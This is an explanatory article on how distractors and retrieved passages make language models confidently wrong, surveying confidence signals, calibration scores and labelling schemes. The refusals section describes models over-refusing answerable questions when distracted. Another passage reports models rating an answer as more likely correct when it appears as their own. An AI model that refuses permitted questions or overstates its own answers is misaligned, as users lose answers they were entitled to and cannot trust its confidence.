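# Irrelevant context and confidently wrong answers from language models

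## Confidence, calibration and the text a model is given

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers a question by continuing the text it receives. That text usually contains more than the question, such as search results, a pasted document, earlier messages, or unneeded details that appear alongside the relevant ones. Researchers call a piece of input a distractor when it does not help to answer the question and may lead the model to a wrong answer. A distractor with no bearing on the question is called irrelevant context. Distractors can make a model less accurate without making it less confident, so that a wrong answer looks as trustworthy as a right one.

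*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem about how much Maria will spend on soap in a year. She buys bars of French soap that cost 8 dollars each and last two months. Working step by step, a model correctly answered that she would need six bars, costing 48 dollars. When Shi and colleagues added a sentence saying that Maria's neighbour buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered 96 dollars.

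The mistake is odd because the neighbour's 10 months appears nowhere in the sum. The model copied the sentence about the neighbour into its working and then left out the division by two. With a second style of prompt, which has the model split the problem into subproblems first, the model used the irrelevant number directly. Its output had Maria buying soap every 10 months and ended at 960 dollars. A third style, which has the model write a short Python program, gave 192.

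The models in that experiment belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family and are long out of date. Shi and colleagues counted right and wrong answers and did not measure confidence. But the printed answers of 96 and 48 both follow the same unqualified "The answer is", and anyone relying on the 96 would also want an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the phrase "So long and thanks for", for which its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one of these, say "all", appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Answering a question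 works the same way. After the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is appended, it gives "Darwin" a high probability too.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(answer | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The prompt x appears in every factor, so adding a sentence about a neighbour can change all of them. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. Jurafsky and Martin wrote in an earlier draft that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes to produce an output. A well-trained model often gives a useless sentence very little influence, but nothing in this procedure removes it beforehand.

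One added sentence can change which answer scores highest and by how much. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives the correct answer, 48 dollars, a probability of 0.70 and gives 96 dollars 0.10. Adding the sentence about the neighbour might change these to 0.30 and 0.35, and the low top score would be a warning. Or it might swap them, so that the wrong answer gets the 0.70 that the correct answer had before.

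Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, with a worked example or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Later tokens depend on these steps as well as on the prompt, so a distractor that the model copies into its working can affect the answer from both places.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested how much surrounding text can change a model's confidence in a fixed answer, using five open models and four question sets. It measured the probability of each model's answer after different lead-in texts, taking a geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that long answers were not penalized. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. Some of that rise is expected, because the models had produced the answers under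 the second prompt. The result shows that an answer's token probability depends on all the text before it, but not what a distractor would do, because the text that Kim and Kang varied was mostly instructions.

### Three families of confidence signal

A confidence signal is any number that someone treats as a model's confidence. Researchers have three main methods for getting one, which differ in how much computation and what access to the model they need. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes both requirements for each method.

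| Signal | How to get it | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" | Text output only | About one run |
| Token probability | Read the probability of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities | One run |
| Agreement among samples | Run the same prompt k times and count how often the most common answer appears | Text output only | k runs |

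Verbal confidence, the percentage a model states when asked how sure it is, is the easiest measure to collect and works with any chatbot. But the model generates that percentage by the same process as the answer, and it tends to give high, round figures. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. Confidence that stays near the maximum can't show the effect of a distractor.

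Changing the prompt can make newer models better calibrated. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. The prompt included a warning that they had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all ten models on that test, from 11.2 to 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1, but only from 12.7 to 9.1 for the newer GPT-5.4.

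A language model computes token probabilities whenever it answers, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. Anyone who runs an open model can read them. For closed models, access depends on the supplier and has been shrinking. Hsiao lists what the main suppliers returned for models released up to March 2026. OpenAI gave probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none for GPT-5, and at most five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and those only in some configurations. Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never supplied them for Claude. Some suppliers still provide them. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing models, colours each word of an answer by its probability for models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI.

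Estimating confidence from agreement among samples requires no special access to the model, but it takes extra time and money. The usual method is self-consistency, which samples several solutions to one prompt and takes the most common answer. If 17 of 20 solutions end at 96 dollars, the system answers 96 and the vote share gives a confidence of 0.85. Shi and colleagues drew 20 samples per problem. For simple classification, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses only four, on the grounds that the gains level off quickly. Free-form answers must also be grouped by meaning, since "1791" and "in the year 1791" should count as the same vote. Semantic entropy does this grouping, then measures how widely the samples are spread across the groups.

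Studies disagree about which confidence signal is best, partly because of how they measure it. Hsiao finds that verbal confidence outperforms a token-based score on the GPT-5 models, whereas older advice favoured token probabilities. But when Kim and Kang changed only the text before the answer, the better-calibrated of the two signals switched in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set. Kim and Kang tested mostly small open models on factual questions, while Hsiao tested large closed models on grading text, so the findings don't contradict each other. Together, though, they make any general ranking of the signals look premature.

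### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, if a model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence each and 80 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points, and if 95 are correct, it is underconfident.

Calibration is a property of a batch of answers and doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right. The calibrated model in this example still gets 20 answers wrong at 80 percent confidence. If 80 percent is the threshold for calling an answer confident, those 20 answers are confidently wrong even though the model is calibrated. A calibrated model can also be unhelpful. If it gives every answer 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time, its confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong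 ones.

Chat models tend to be overconfident even without irrelevant context. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and took the token probabilities of the four options as confidence. After tuning, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by about 13 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format widened it by nearly 3 more. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its accuracy rose from 49 percent in the raw version to 58 percent in the tuned version with chat format, while the gap grew from 6 points to 42.

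The same researchers then showed each model an identically worded answer, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The stated percentage was 18 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

### Where the extra text comes from

Nobody slips a neighbour's shampoo into a real question on purpose. In deployed systems a large share of the distractors come from search. A model can answer some questions from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever training has stored in its weights. The location of the Louvre is a safe bet. Last week's news is not there, and neither is a company's internal paperwork, and models sometimes make things up even about old and public facts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tries to fix this by searching a collection for passages and giving them to the model along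 with the question. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of when *The Magic Flute* had its premiere. A typical system handles it like this:

1. **Query.** The system takes the user's question and may rewrite it as one or more search queries.
2. **Retriever.** A fast search compares the query with every passage in the collection. In one common design a small model has already turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that scoring a passage takes a single cheap multiplication of two lists.
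3. **Reranker.** A slower and more accurate model looks at the query and each candidate passage together, scores the pair, and puts the candidates in a new order.
4. **Passages.** The system pastes the top few into the prompt, together with the question and a line such as "Based on these texts, answer this question".
5. **Answer.** The language model continues the text, ideally with "1791" and a pointer to the passage that gives the date.

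Systems vary in how many passages they retrieve and how many they give the model. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that retrieves 20 passages per question and passes on the best five.

Those five passages score highest for relevance, but a high score does not guarantee that a passage contains the answer. A page about the opera's cast, or about a revival in another city, can score very well without mentioning 1791. A system that always gives the model its top five passages will do so even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. Even when the search succeeds, perhaps one of the five is the gold passage, which contains the evidence, and the other four are there because they looked similar. Rerankers reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. In basic RAG, developers also do not train the model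 to sort the passages. They give it the passages and, in the words of Jurafsky and Martin, "hope that it will correctly figure out which passages are useful".

In the formula above, the retrieved passages are part of x, just as the neighbour is in the soap problem. They can lead the model to a wrong answer even when its parametric knowledge would have been enough. A model that answers "1791" with no passages may give a different year after reading about the revival.

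### Wrong, unsure, or both

If one distractor is added to each of the earlier 100 questions, which the model answers at 80 percent confidence and gets 80 right, several things can happen. Accuracy and confidence may both fall to 60 percent. The model is then less accurate, but the user can see that its confidence is lower, and a system that passes doubtful answers to a person would still catch many of the errors. Accuracy and confidence may instead both stay at 80 percent, in which case the distractors have had no effect and the confidence is still correct. The outcome is worse if accuracy falls to 60 percent while confidence stays at 80, because the model then gives 40 confidently wrong answers instead of 20, and the user can't detect the increase from the confidence scores.

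Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the first case from the last, and it is all that was reported for the soap problem and in much of the work on distractors. Confidence alone isn't enough either, because whether a steady score is good depends on whether the answers stayed correct.

Models do sometimes become less confident, as they should, when irrelevant text is added. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes a test in which reasoning models received zero to ten distractors per question, all of them "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but don't help. The test measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability around. Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors, so confidence fell. The calculation used the ten most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's interface returned fewer than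 ten for GPT-5.4, so an outsider could not have run the same check on that model.

A model can still be overconfident when its average confidence falls. Mean confidence can drop by 5 points while accuracy drops by 20, and a few wrong answers can stay at 95 percent confidence while confidence in the rest falls. Some answers are also confidently wrong without any added text, so attributing an error to a distractor requires comparing the same model's answers to the same question with and without the extra text.

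## Irrelevant, related, misleading and conflicting context

How a model should respond to added text depends on what the text contains. A paragraph about bread should not change how sure a model is of an opera's date, but one that gives a different date probably should, unless the model has good reason to reject it.

The made-up passages in this table show the difference, using the question of when *The Magic Flute* premiered. The correct answer is 1791. The misleading passage gives the city and year of the premiere of *Don Giovanni*, another Mozart opera, a mix-up that a careless web page might contain.

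| Kind | Sample passage | What an ideal model does |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | "A sourdough starter needs regular feeding with flour and water." | Ignores it |
| Related distractor | "Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto of *The Magic Flute* and sang Papageno in the first production." | Ignores it and uses its own knowledge |
| Misleading context | "*The Magic Flute* had its premiere in Prague in 1787." | Discounts it |
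| Conflicting context | The Prague passage, together with "*The Magic Flute* had its premiere in Vienna on 30 September 1791." | Reports the conflict |

The advice for related distractors assumes that the model may answer from memory, which many systems don't allow. A company that builds an assistant for its own paperwork usually prefers "the documents don't cover this" to a guess. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, told models to reply NO-RESPONSE if no document contained the answer and not to use their own knowledge. Under that instruction, answering "1791" from memory is a mistake, even though it is true.

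A model can discount a misleading passage only if it has other information to compare it with. The date of a famous opera probably appeared many times in a large model's training data. But if the question is about a firm's travel policy and the only passage is wrong, the model cannot detect the error. The best it can do is give the passage's answer and name the source.

The kinds also overlap, because "misleading" describes how a passage relates to the truth and "conflicting" describes how it relates to the model's other information. If a model has learned the correct date, the Prague passage conflicts with its parametric knowledge even when it is the only passage. A correct passage can also conflict with a model's parametric knowledge if that knowledge is wrong.

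### The labels researchers use

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method for training models to state better-calibrated confidence when a search returns poor passages. They sort passages into four classes. Gold passages support the correct answer, and counterfactual passages support a wrong one. Relevant passages share the question's topic but don't contain enough to answer it, and irrelevant passages are unrelated to the question. The relevant class includes passages about the right entity that lack the needed fact, passages with the right kind of fact about the wrong entity, and general background. For the opera, these could be passages on Schikaneder, the premiere of *Don Giovanni*, and Viennese theatre, respectively.

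The two papers use the word "relevant" differently. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage relevant if it contains the correct answer or part of it, and irrelevant otherwise. The passage on Schikaneder is therefore "relevant" in one paper and "irrelevant" in the other.

Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write four types of distracting passage. A related-topic passage is like the one on Schikaneder. A hypothetical passage gives a different answer for a different situation ("Had Mozart fallen ill that summer, the opera would have opened in 1792"). A negation passage includes a wrong answer only to deny it ("It is a common misconception that the opera had its premiere in 1787"). A modal-statement passage gives a wrong answer with a hedge ("The opera may have had its premiere in 1787").

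Other tests use their own terms for distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, "hard negatives" must match a problem's topic and style without changing its correct answer. *MUDDLE* (2026) uses whole documents as distractors and separates topical noise from random noise. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting test for research agents, has irrelevant documents, "off-entity" documents, and "counterfactual-history" documents, which give a plausible but wrong reading of the past data. *WinSyn* (2026) adds distractors to collections of workplace email. These include routine notices, messages about a parallel project, and "correction chains", which are threads where a later message corrects an earlier misstatement.

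The labels line up roughly as follows.

| Kind | Liu and colleagues | Amiraz and colleagues | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Irrelevant | Part of "irrelevant", but none of the four written types | Random noise, process noise |
| Related distractor | Relevant | Related topic | Hard negative, topical noise, off-entity |
| Between related and misleading | No separate class | Hypothetical, negation | None |
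| Misleading context | Counterfactual | Modal statement | Counterfactual history |
| Conflicting context | Gold and counterfactual together | No separate type | Correction chain |

### Distractors in multiple-choice tests

In research on multiple-choice tests, a distractor is a wrong answer option. Chhikara (2025) uses the word this way in *Mind the Confidence Gap*. Someone who reads only the abstract could conclude that distractors make models more accurate and better calibrated.

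Chhikara asked nine models factual questions, first without answer options and then with four, one of them correct. The prompt guaranteed that the answer was among the options. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 35 to 73 percent with the options, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy shrank from 45 points to about 4. On the easier TriviaQA, the gap shrank for most models but grew slightly for GPT-4o, from 7.1 to 8.3 points, and for GPT-4-turbo, from 2.5 to 4.8.

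The added text contained the answer, so a model that picked at random would have scored 25 percent. GPT-4o's average confidence on SimpleQA also appears to have changed little, from roughly 80 percent without the options to somewhere in the 70s with them, so most of the improvement came from accuracy rising toward that level. Chhikara likens the format to retrieval-augmented generation, but retrieved passages don't always contain the answer. These results don't show the effect of irrelevant or misleading context.

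### Passages that fit no label well

A passage that calls 1787 a "common misconception" is literally true, but a reader who believes it learns only that 1787 is wrong, not that the answer is 1791. The passage is a related distractor because it asserts no wrong answer. But it puts a wrong answer next to the key words of the question, and a model that misses the denial will treat the passage as evidence for 1787.

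In one example from Amiraz and colleagues, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a popular mistake and denies the connection twice. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although the prompt also contained the correct passage.

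Oddly, they file that passage under modal statements, not negation. One of their negation passages, about who wrote "Roses are red", has the reverse problem. The expected answer is Edmund Spenser. The passage denies that Chaucer wrote the lines, but it also plainly asserts that the earliest such verses came from French poetry, particularly Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered Ronsard. It took its answer from that misleading assertion rather than misreading the denial. Comparisons between the four types are therefore only approximate, and Amiraz and colleagues add that the types do not cover every way a passage can distract.

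Passages found by an ordinary search can be just as hard to classify. The cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network in April 2005. When asked for that date, a small Llama model answered 2007. The retrieved passage was about a later English version, which reached the channel in September 2007. The passage can be entirely true, and it isn't presented as a description of the first broadcast, but it has a date, a channel and the right title. A careful reader could accept all of it and still give the right answer, so it is a related distractor, even though it misled the model.

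Some passages hold only part of an answer. In their instructions for writing distractors, Liu and colleagues use the question of whether the box office receipts of the 2017 film *Wonder Woman* would cover the cost of a Boeing 737. They say a passage giving the plane's price is not a valid distractor, because it could answer the question when combined with a passage on the film's receipts. Without that second passage, the model has relevant but insufficient material. The same passage can be evidence in one set and a distractor in another, so some systems judge whether the whole set is sufficient instead of grading passages one at a time.

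Splitting a document can also change which type of context it is. A full correction chain contains both the error and its correction, so a model that reads to the end can resolve the conflict. But retrieval systems usually split documents into passages, and the model may receive the error without the correction, which turns conflicting context into misleading context.

### Why sources disagree

Telling a model to report conflicts between sources is the right advice for only some disagreements. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with their Google results and had expert annotators determine whether and why the results differed. In 161 cases there was no real conflict. In 115 the answers were different but compatible, and a good response would combine them. Another 115 involved contested opinions or research findings, where the model should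 summarize the debate neutrally. In 62 some of the sources were out of date, so the model should prefer the newer ones. Only 5 involved a source that was probably false, which the model should disregard.

Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce disagreement, so the proportions are weak evidence about searches in general. Still, outdated pages outnumbered false ones twelve to one. Most research on misinformation has used passages that a program altered to make them wrong, and a model may respond to those quite differently than to a page that was correct three years ago.

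Related passages do not count as conflicting in this scheme, even when they contain a different date. For example, the *Titanic* left Southampton on 10 April 1912 and anchored at Queenstown on 11 April, so a page that gives only the Queenstown date does not contradict one that gives the Southampton date.

Documents may also seem to conflict because the question is ambiguous. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Michael Jordan's birth year. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a doctored one gives 1998. The ideal response identifies both men, gives their birth years, and leaves out 1998. A model is wrong if it gives only one year or reports all three as a dispute.

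So to respond well, a model has to recognize what kind of disagreement it faces. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested this on 406 of the same questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the correct one of the five types 70 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for always choosing "no conflict". Eleven decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text, scored between 50 and 67 percent. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the decision models' choices, which is a little worrying because one of the options is "outdated information".

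### Three rules for ideal behaviour

Liu and colleagues propose a simpler standard, which covers the stated confidence as well as the answer. Write f(q, P) for the answer and confidence that a model gives to question q with passages P, and f(q, ∅) for what it gives with no passages at all. Their three rules are:

1. Conflict independence: if any passage supports a wrong answer, f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅). The model falls back on its parametric knowledge.
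2. Noise invariance: f(q, P) ≈ f(q, P without the irrelevant passages). Text about bread changes neither the answer nor the confidence.
3. Parametric fallback: if P contains no gold passage, f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅).

Noise invariance is hard to dispute. Parametric fallback is reasonable where the system allows answers from memory, but it may be too strict about related passages. Liu and colleagues suggest that text about the right entity can help a model retrieve an answer from memory or detect that it has none. In the *Wonder Woman* case, two passages each contain half the answer. Neither would count as stating the answer, so a model that followed the rules literally would ignore evidence that settles the question.

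A model cannot tell which passages are gold, so the prompt that Liu and colleagues use replaces "supports the correct answer" with "states an answer, right or wrong". The model should follow the passage if exactly one states an answer, and rely on its own knowledge if several state contradictory answers. Given only the Prague passage, a model following the formal rules would answer 1791 from memory, while one following the prompt would answer 1787. The prompt version is probably the only workable one, but it doesn't protect against a lone misleading passage.

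Conflict independence is the most debatable of the three. Taken literally, it means that one false page among ten is enough to make the model discard the other nine. The model can also discard a correct answer that the passages contain. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. The gold passage gives the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two counterfactual passages give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80 percent confidence. After training, it identified the contradiction, fell back on its internal knowledge and gave an answer found in none of the passages, "Xenon Prime", with 10 percent confidence.

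They present this as a success, and it is one for calibration, because 10 percent confidence in a wrong answer is much better than 80 percent. But a response that listed the three planets and explained that the sources disagreed would have given the user the correct answer to check. The required format of one answer and one percentage didn't allow this.

Falling back on memory is hardest to justify when a passage is newer than the training data. Cattan and colleagues use the question of how many countries have recognized same-sex marriage, for which their search results gave 35, 37 and 38, depending largely on when each page appeared. If a model learned 35 in training, conflict independence requires it to answer 35, although a newer page has the current figure. It must also be as confident as it would be with no passages, so if that confidence was high, the model gives a wrong answer confidently.

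Liu and colleagues accept that a contradicting passage may be correct and that the model's memory may be out of date. They defend the rule as a cautious choice for calibration, not as the best way to find the truth. In one place they describe the aim as either expressing high uncertainty or reverting to memory. These are different policies, and only expressing high uncertainty would be safe for the marriage question.

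Their experiments don't settle the matter. They conclude that the fallback does not hurt accuracy, but after training, average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for only three of their four models and fell by about 5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate check, they replaced that model's original responses with the trained model's responses, for the questions under one rule at a time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 41 points to between 34 and 38 each time, and to 27 when they replaced all the responses. Training therefore helped narrow the gap in each situation, but the check included no alternative policy, such as trusting the newest passage or the majority. It also didn't treat outdated information as a separate case. The counterfactual passages came from a model told to contradict the correct answer, so a passage that disagreed with the gold one was never a newer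 and better source.

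## How confidently wrong answers are counted

Under the rule of noise invariance, irrelevant text should change neither a model's answer nor its confidence. Researchers can test this by asking each question twice, once clean and once with a distractor added, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. This paired design separates the errors that a distractor causes from those the model makes anyway:

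1. Ask every question clean, and record each answer and its confidence.
2. Pick out the questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Ask those questions again with the distractor, and sort the responses into correct, wrong and refused.
4. For every answer that went from correct to wrong (a flip), compare the confidence before and after.

The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of questions the model answered correctly without the added text. It measures harm better than the drop in accuracy does, because added text can also turn some wrong answers into right ones, which makes the drop smaller. The questions the model got wrong without the added text are still worth asking again with it, since the scores described below use the whole set.

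The clean prompt depends on the distractor. If the distractor is an extra sentence in a word problem, the clean prompt is the problem without that sentence. If the distractor is a set of retrieved passages, the clean prompt could be the question with the gold passage alone or with no passages. Liu and colleagues add two noise passages to a gold passage and compare this with the gold passage alone, so the noise is the only difference. If the distracted prompt has no gold passage, the fair comparison is the bare question. Comparing the distracted prompt with one that has the gold passage would mix the effect of the distractor with the effect of losing the evidence.

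Testing only the questions a model first answered correctly also means that some answers will change to wrong by chance. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each of 100 questions right on any run. It gets about 90 right, and if someone reruns those 90 without a distractor, about 9 will be wrong. A second run without the distractor would measure this background rate. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) reduce the problem in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* by drawing 15 answers per question. They call a question mostly correct if more than 60 percent of the answers are right and mostly wrong if fewer than 40 percent are, and they look at questions that go from mostly correct to mostly wrong when a misleading passage is added.

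Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, use several distractors per question and compute two scores. With clean confidence p and confidence pⱼ under distractor j, the scores over k distractors are:

μ = (1/k) × Σ pⱼ, counting only the distractors that change the answer

δ = | p − average of all pⱼ |

The confidence gap δ is not enough without μ. If four distractors each change a correct answer given with 0.9 confidence to a wrong one given with the same confidence, δ is zero but μ is 0.9. Neither score accounts for whether the answer without distractors was correct, so both measure how stable the answers are rather than how much harm the distractors do.

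### Four scores

Let cᵢ be the confidence of answer i, from 0 to 1. Let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let N be the number of answers.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin Bₘ, weighted by the bin's size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × | accuracy(Bₘ) − mean confidence(Bₘ) |

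ECE measures calibration alone, so a model with the same confidence on every answer can still get a perfect score of zero. The score also depends on the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out. However, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE with 5 to 25 bins and reached the same conclusions.

ECE also needs confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, which semantic entropy doesn't provide. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the usual fix, which gives the most uncertain answer in a batch a confidence of 0 and the least uncertain a confidence of 1. In a paired test, this can hide the effect of distractors. If they raise the entropy of every answer by the same amount and the researcher rescales the answers with and without distractors separately, the two sets of confidence scores are identical.

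**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model gets its best expected score by giving its true chance of being right. But the score combines accuracy, calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, so a change in it doesn't show which of the three changed. It can even look good when accuracy falls sharply. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 had its worst ECE on Chinese questions, 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.196. Similarly, a model that gets every question wrong at confidence 0.4 has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.21 of a calibrated model that is right 70 percent of the time at confidence 0.7.

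**AUROC** is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ is the confidence of a correct answer and c⁻ that of a wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence score leaves it unchanged, so it can't detect overconfidence.

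**The confidently wrong rate** is the share of all answers that are wrong and have confidence above a threshold t:

CW(t) = (number of answers with yᵢ = 0 and cᵢ > t) / N

Of the four measures, this is the closest to what a user cares about, but it depends on t. A model can bring it to zero by giving low confidence to every answer, including the correct ones.

Studies also divide by different totals, so their percentages are not always directly comparable. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports the share of all cases in which the answer was wrong and the stated confidence was at least 9 out of 10. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, about 15 percent for GPT-4o.

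The rate of confidently wrong answers can be much higher as a share of wrong answers than as a share of all answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on questions about synthetic financial documents. The models received either only the documents they needed or the full folder, where other files buried the evidence. With the full folder, 167 wrong answers came with a confidence score, and 120 of them (72 percent) had a score of 80 or more. Those 120 were about 16 percent of the 737 answers that Sánchez graded.

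### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 clean questions at confidence 0.9 and gets 90 right. With a distractor, it gets 70 right. The table shows three possibilities for its confidence with the distractor, using t = 0.8 for the confidently wrong rate.

| Case | Correct | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 0.9 on every answer | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 10% |
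| Distracted, confidence unchanged | 70 | 0.9 on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Distracted, confidence lower everywhere | 70 | 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Distracted, confidence lower on errors | 70 | 0.9 if correct, 0.3 if wrong | 0.16 | 0.03 | 1 | 0% |

If the 10 questions the model got wrong without the distractor stay wrong with it, the distractor caused 20 of the 30 errors. The flip rate is then 20 out of the 90 questions the model originally got right, or 22 percent. If the model's confidence doesn't change, all 30 errors count as confidently wrong.

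Lowering confidence to 0.7 on every answer brings ECE back to zero. The user now knows that about 30 answers are wrong but not which ones, and AUROC is still 0.5. The confidently wrong rate is zero only because 0.7 is below the threshold. At t = 0.6 it would be 30 percent again.

The last case is by far the most useful, because a user can discard the answers with 0.3 confidence and keep 70 correct ones. But its ECE is 0.16, much worse than the zero of the case in which confidence doesn't help at all, so anyone choosing between the two by ECE would pick the less useful one.

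### Averages that mislead

In the example, ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 although the model never becomes more confident. When a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so if mean confidence stays the same, a fall in accuracy raises ECE by the same amount. A finding that distractors "worsen calibration" may therefore mean only that the model makes more mistakes without a matching drop in confidence. This is still a problem, but a different one from distractors making the model more confident.

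A distractor can also make a model look better calibrated by lowering its accuracy. A model that has confidence 0.7 and is right 90 percent of the time is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.20. If a distractor cuts its accuracy to 70 percent and its confidence stays at 0.7, ECE falls to zero.

Mean confidence can also mislead, because it can fall while confidence in wrong answers stays the same. Suppose that confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on the 70 correct answers but stays at 0.9 on the 30 wrong ones. The mean drops to 0.83, but every wrong answer now has higher confidence than every correct one, so AUROC is 0. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had the highest mean confidence, 9.4 out of 10, but a high-confidence error rate of only 6.7 percent. Perplexity had the lowest mean, 8.8, and a rate of 15 percent.

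### Refusals

Many studies drop refusals before they measure calibration, because a refusal contains no answer to score for confidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this. The choice is reasonable, but it changes the sample. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right without distracting context, it might refuse 40 of them when distracted and get 54 of the other 60 right at confidence 0.9. Its ECE would then be zero and its accuracy on the questions it answered would still be 90 percent, so neither measure would show that it gave 36 fewer correct answers.

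Counting refusals as wrong distorts the count in a different way. A model that refuses and states that it is 95 percent sure the passages lack the answer would count as confidently wrong, even if the passages do lack it. Refusals should therefore be reported separately. Zhou, Huang and colleagues do this, and they define over-refusal as the share of refusals among questions the model should be able to answer, judging by its results without passages. The paired design gives a similar figure directly, as the share of questions the model answers correctly without the distractor that it refuses with it.

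Despite its name, Sánchez's "confident wrong" rate has no confidence threshold. It counts wrong answers that a model gave before its search budget ran out and excludes those it gave afterward. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the rate fell from 10.6 percent with only the needed documents to 5.7 percent with the full folder, even though accuracy fell from 89.4 to 77.9 percent. Over half of its full-folder answers came after the budget ran out, so most of its errors were not counted.

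### Wrong grades

All of these scores depend on the answers being marked correctly. Liu and colleagues tidy up the text of a response, then accept it if it contains a correct answer as a substring. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but if the correct answer is "1791", it also accepts "not 1791" and "either 1787 or 1791". The second kind of response is a particular risk in tests with conflicting passages.

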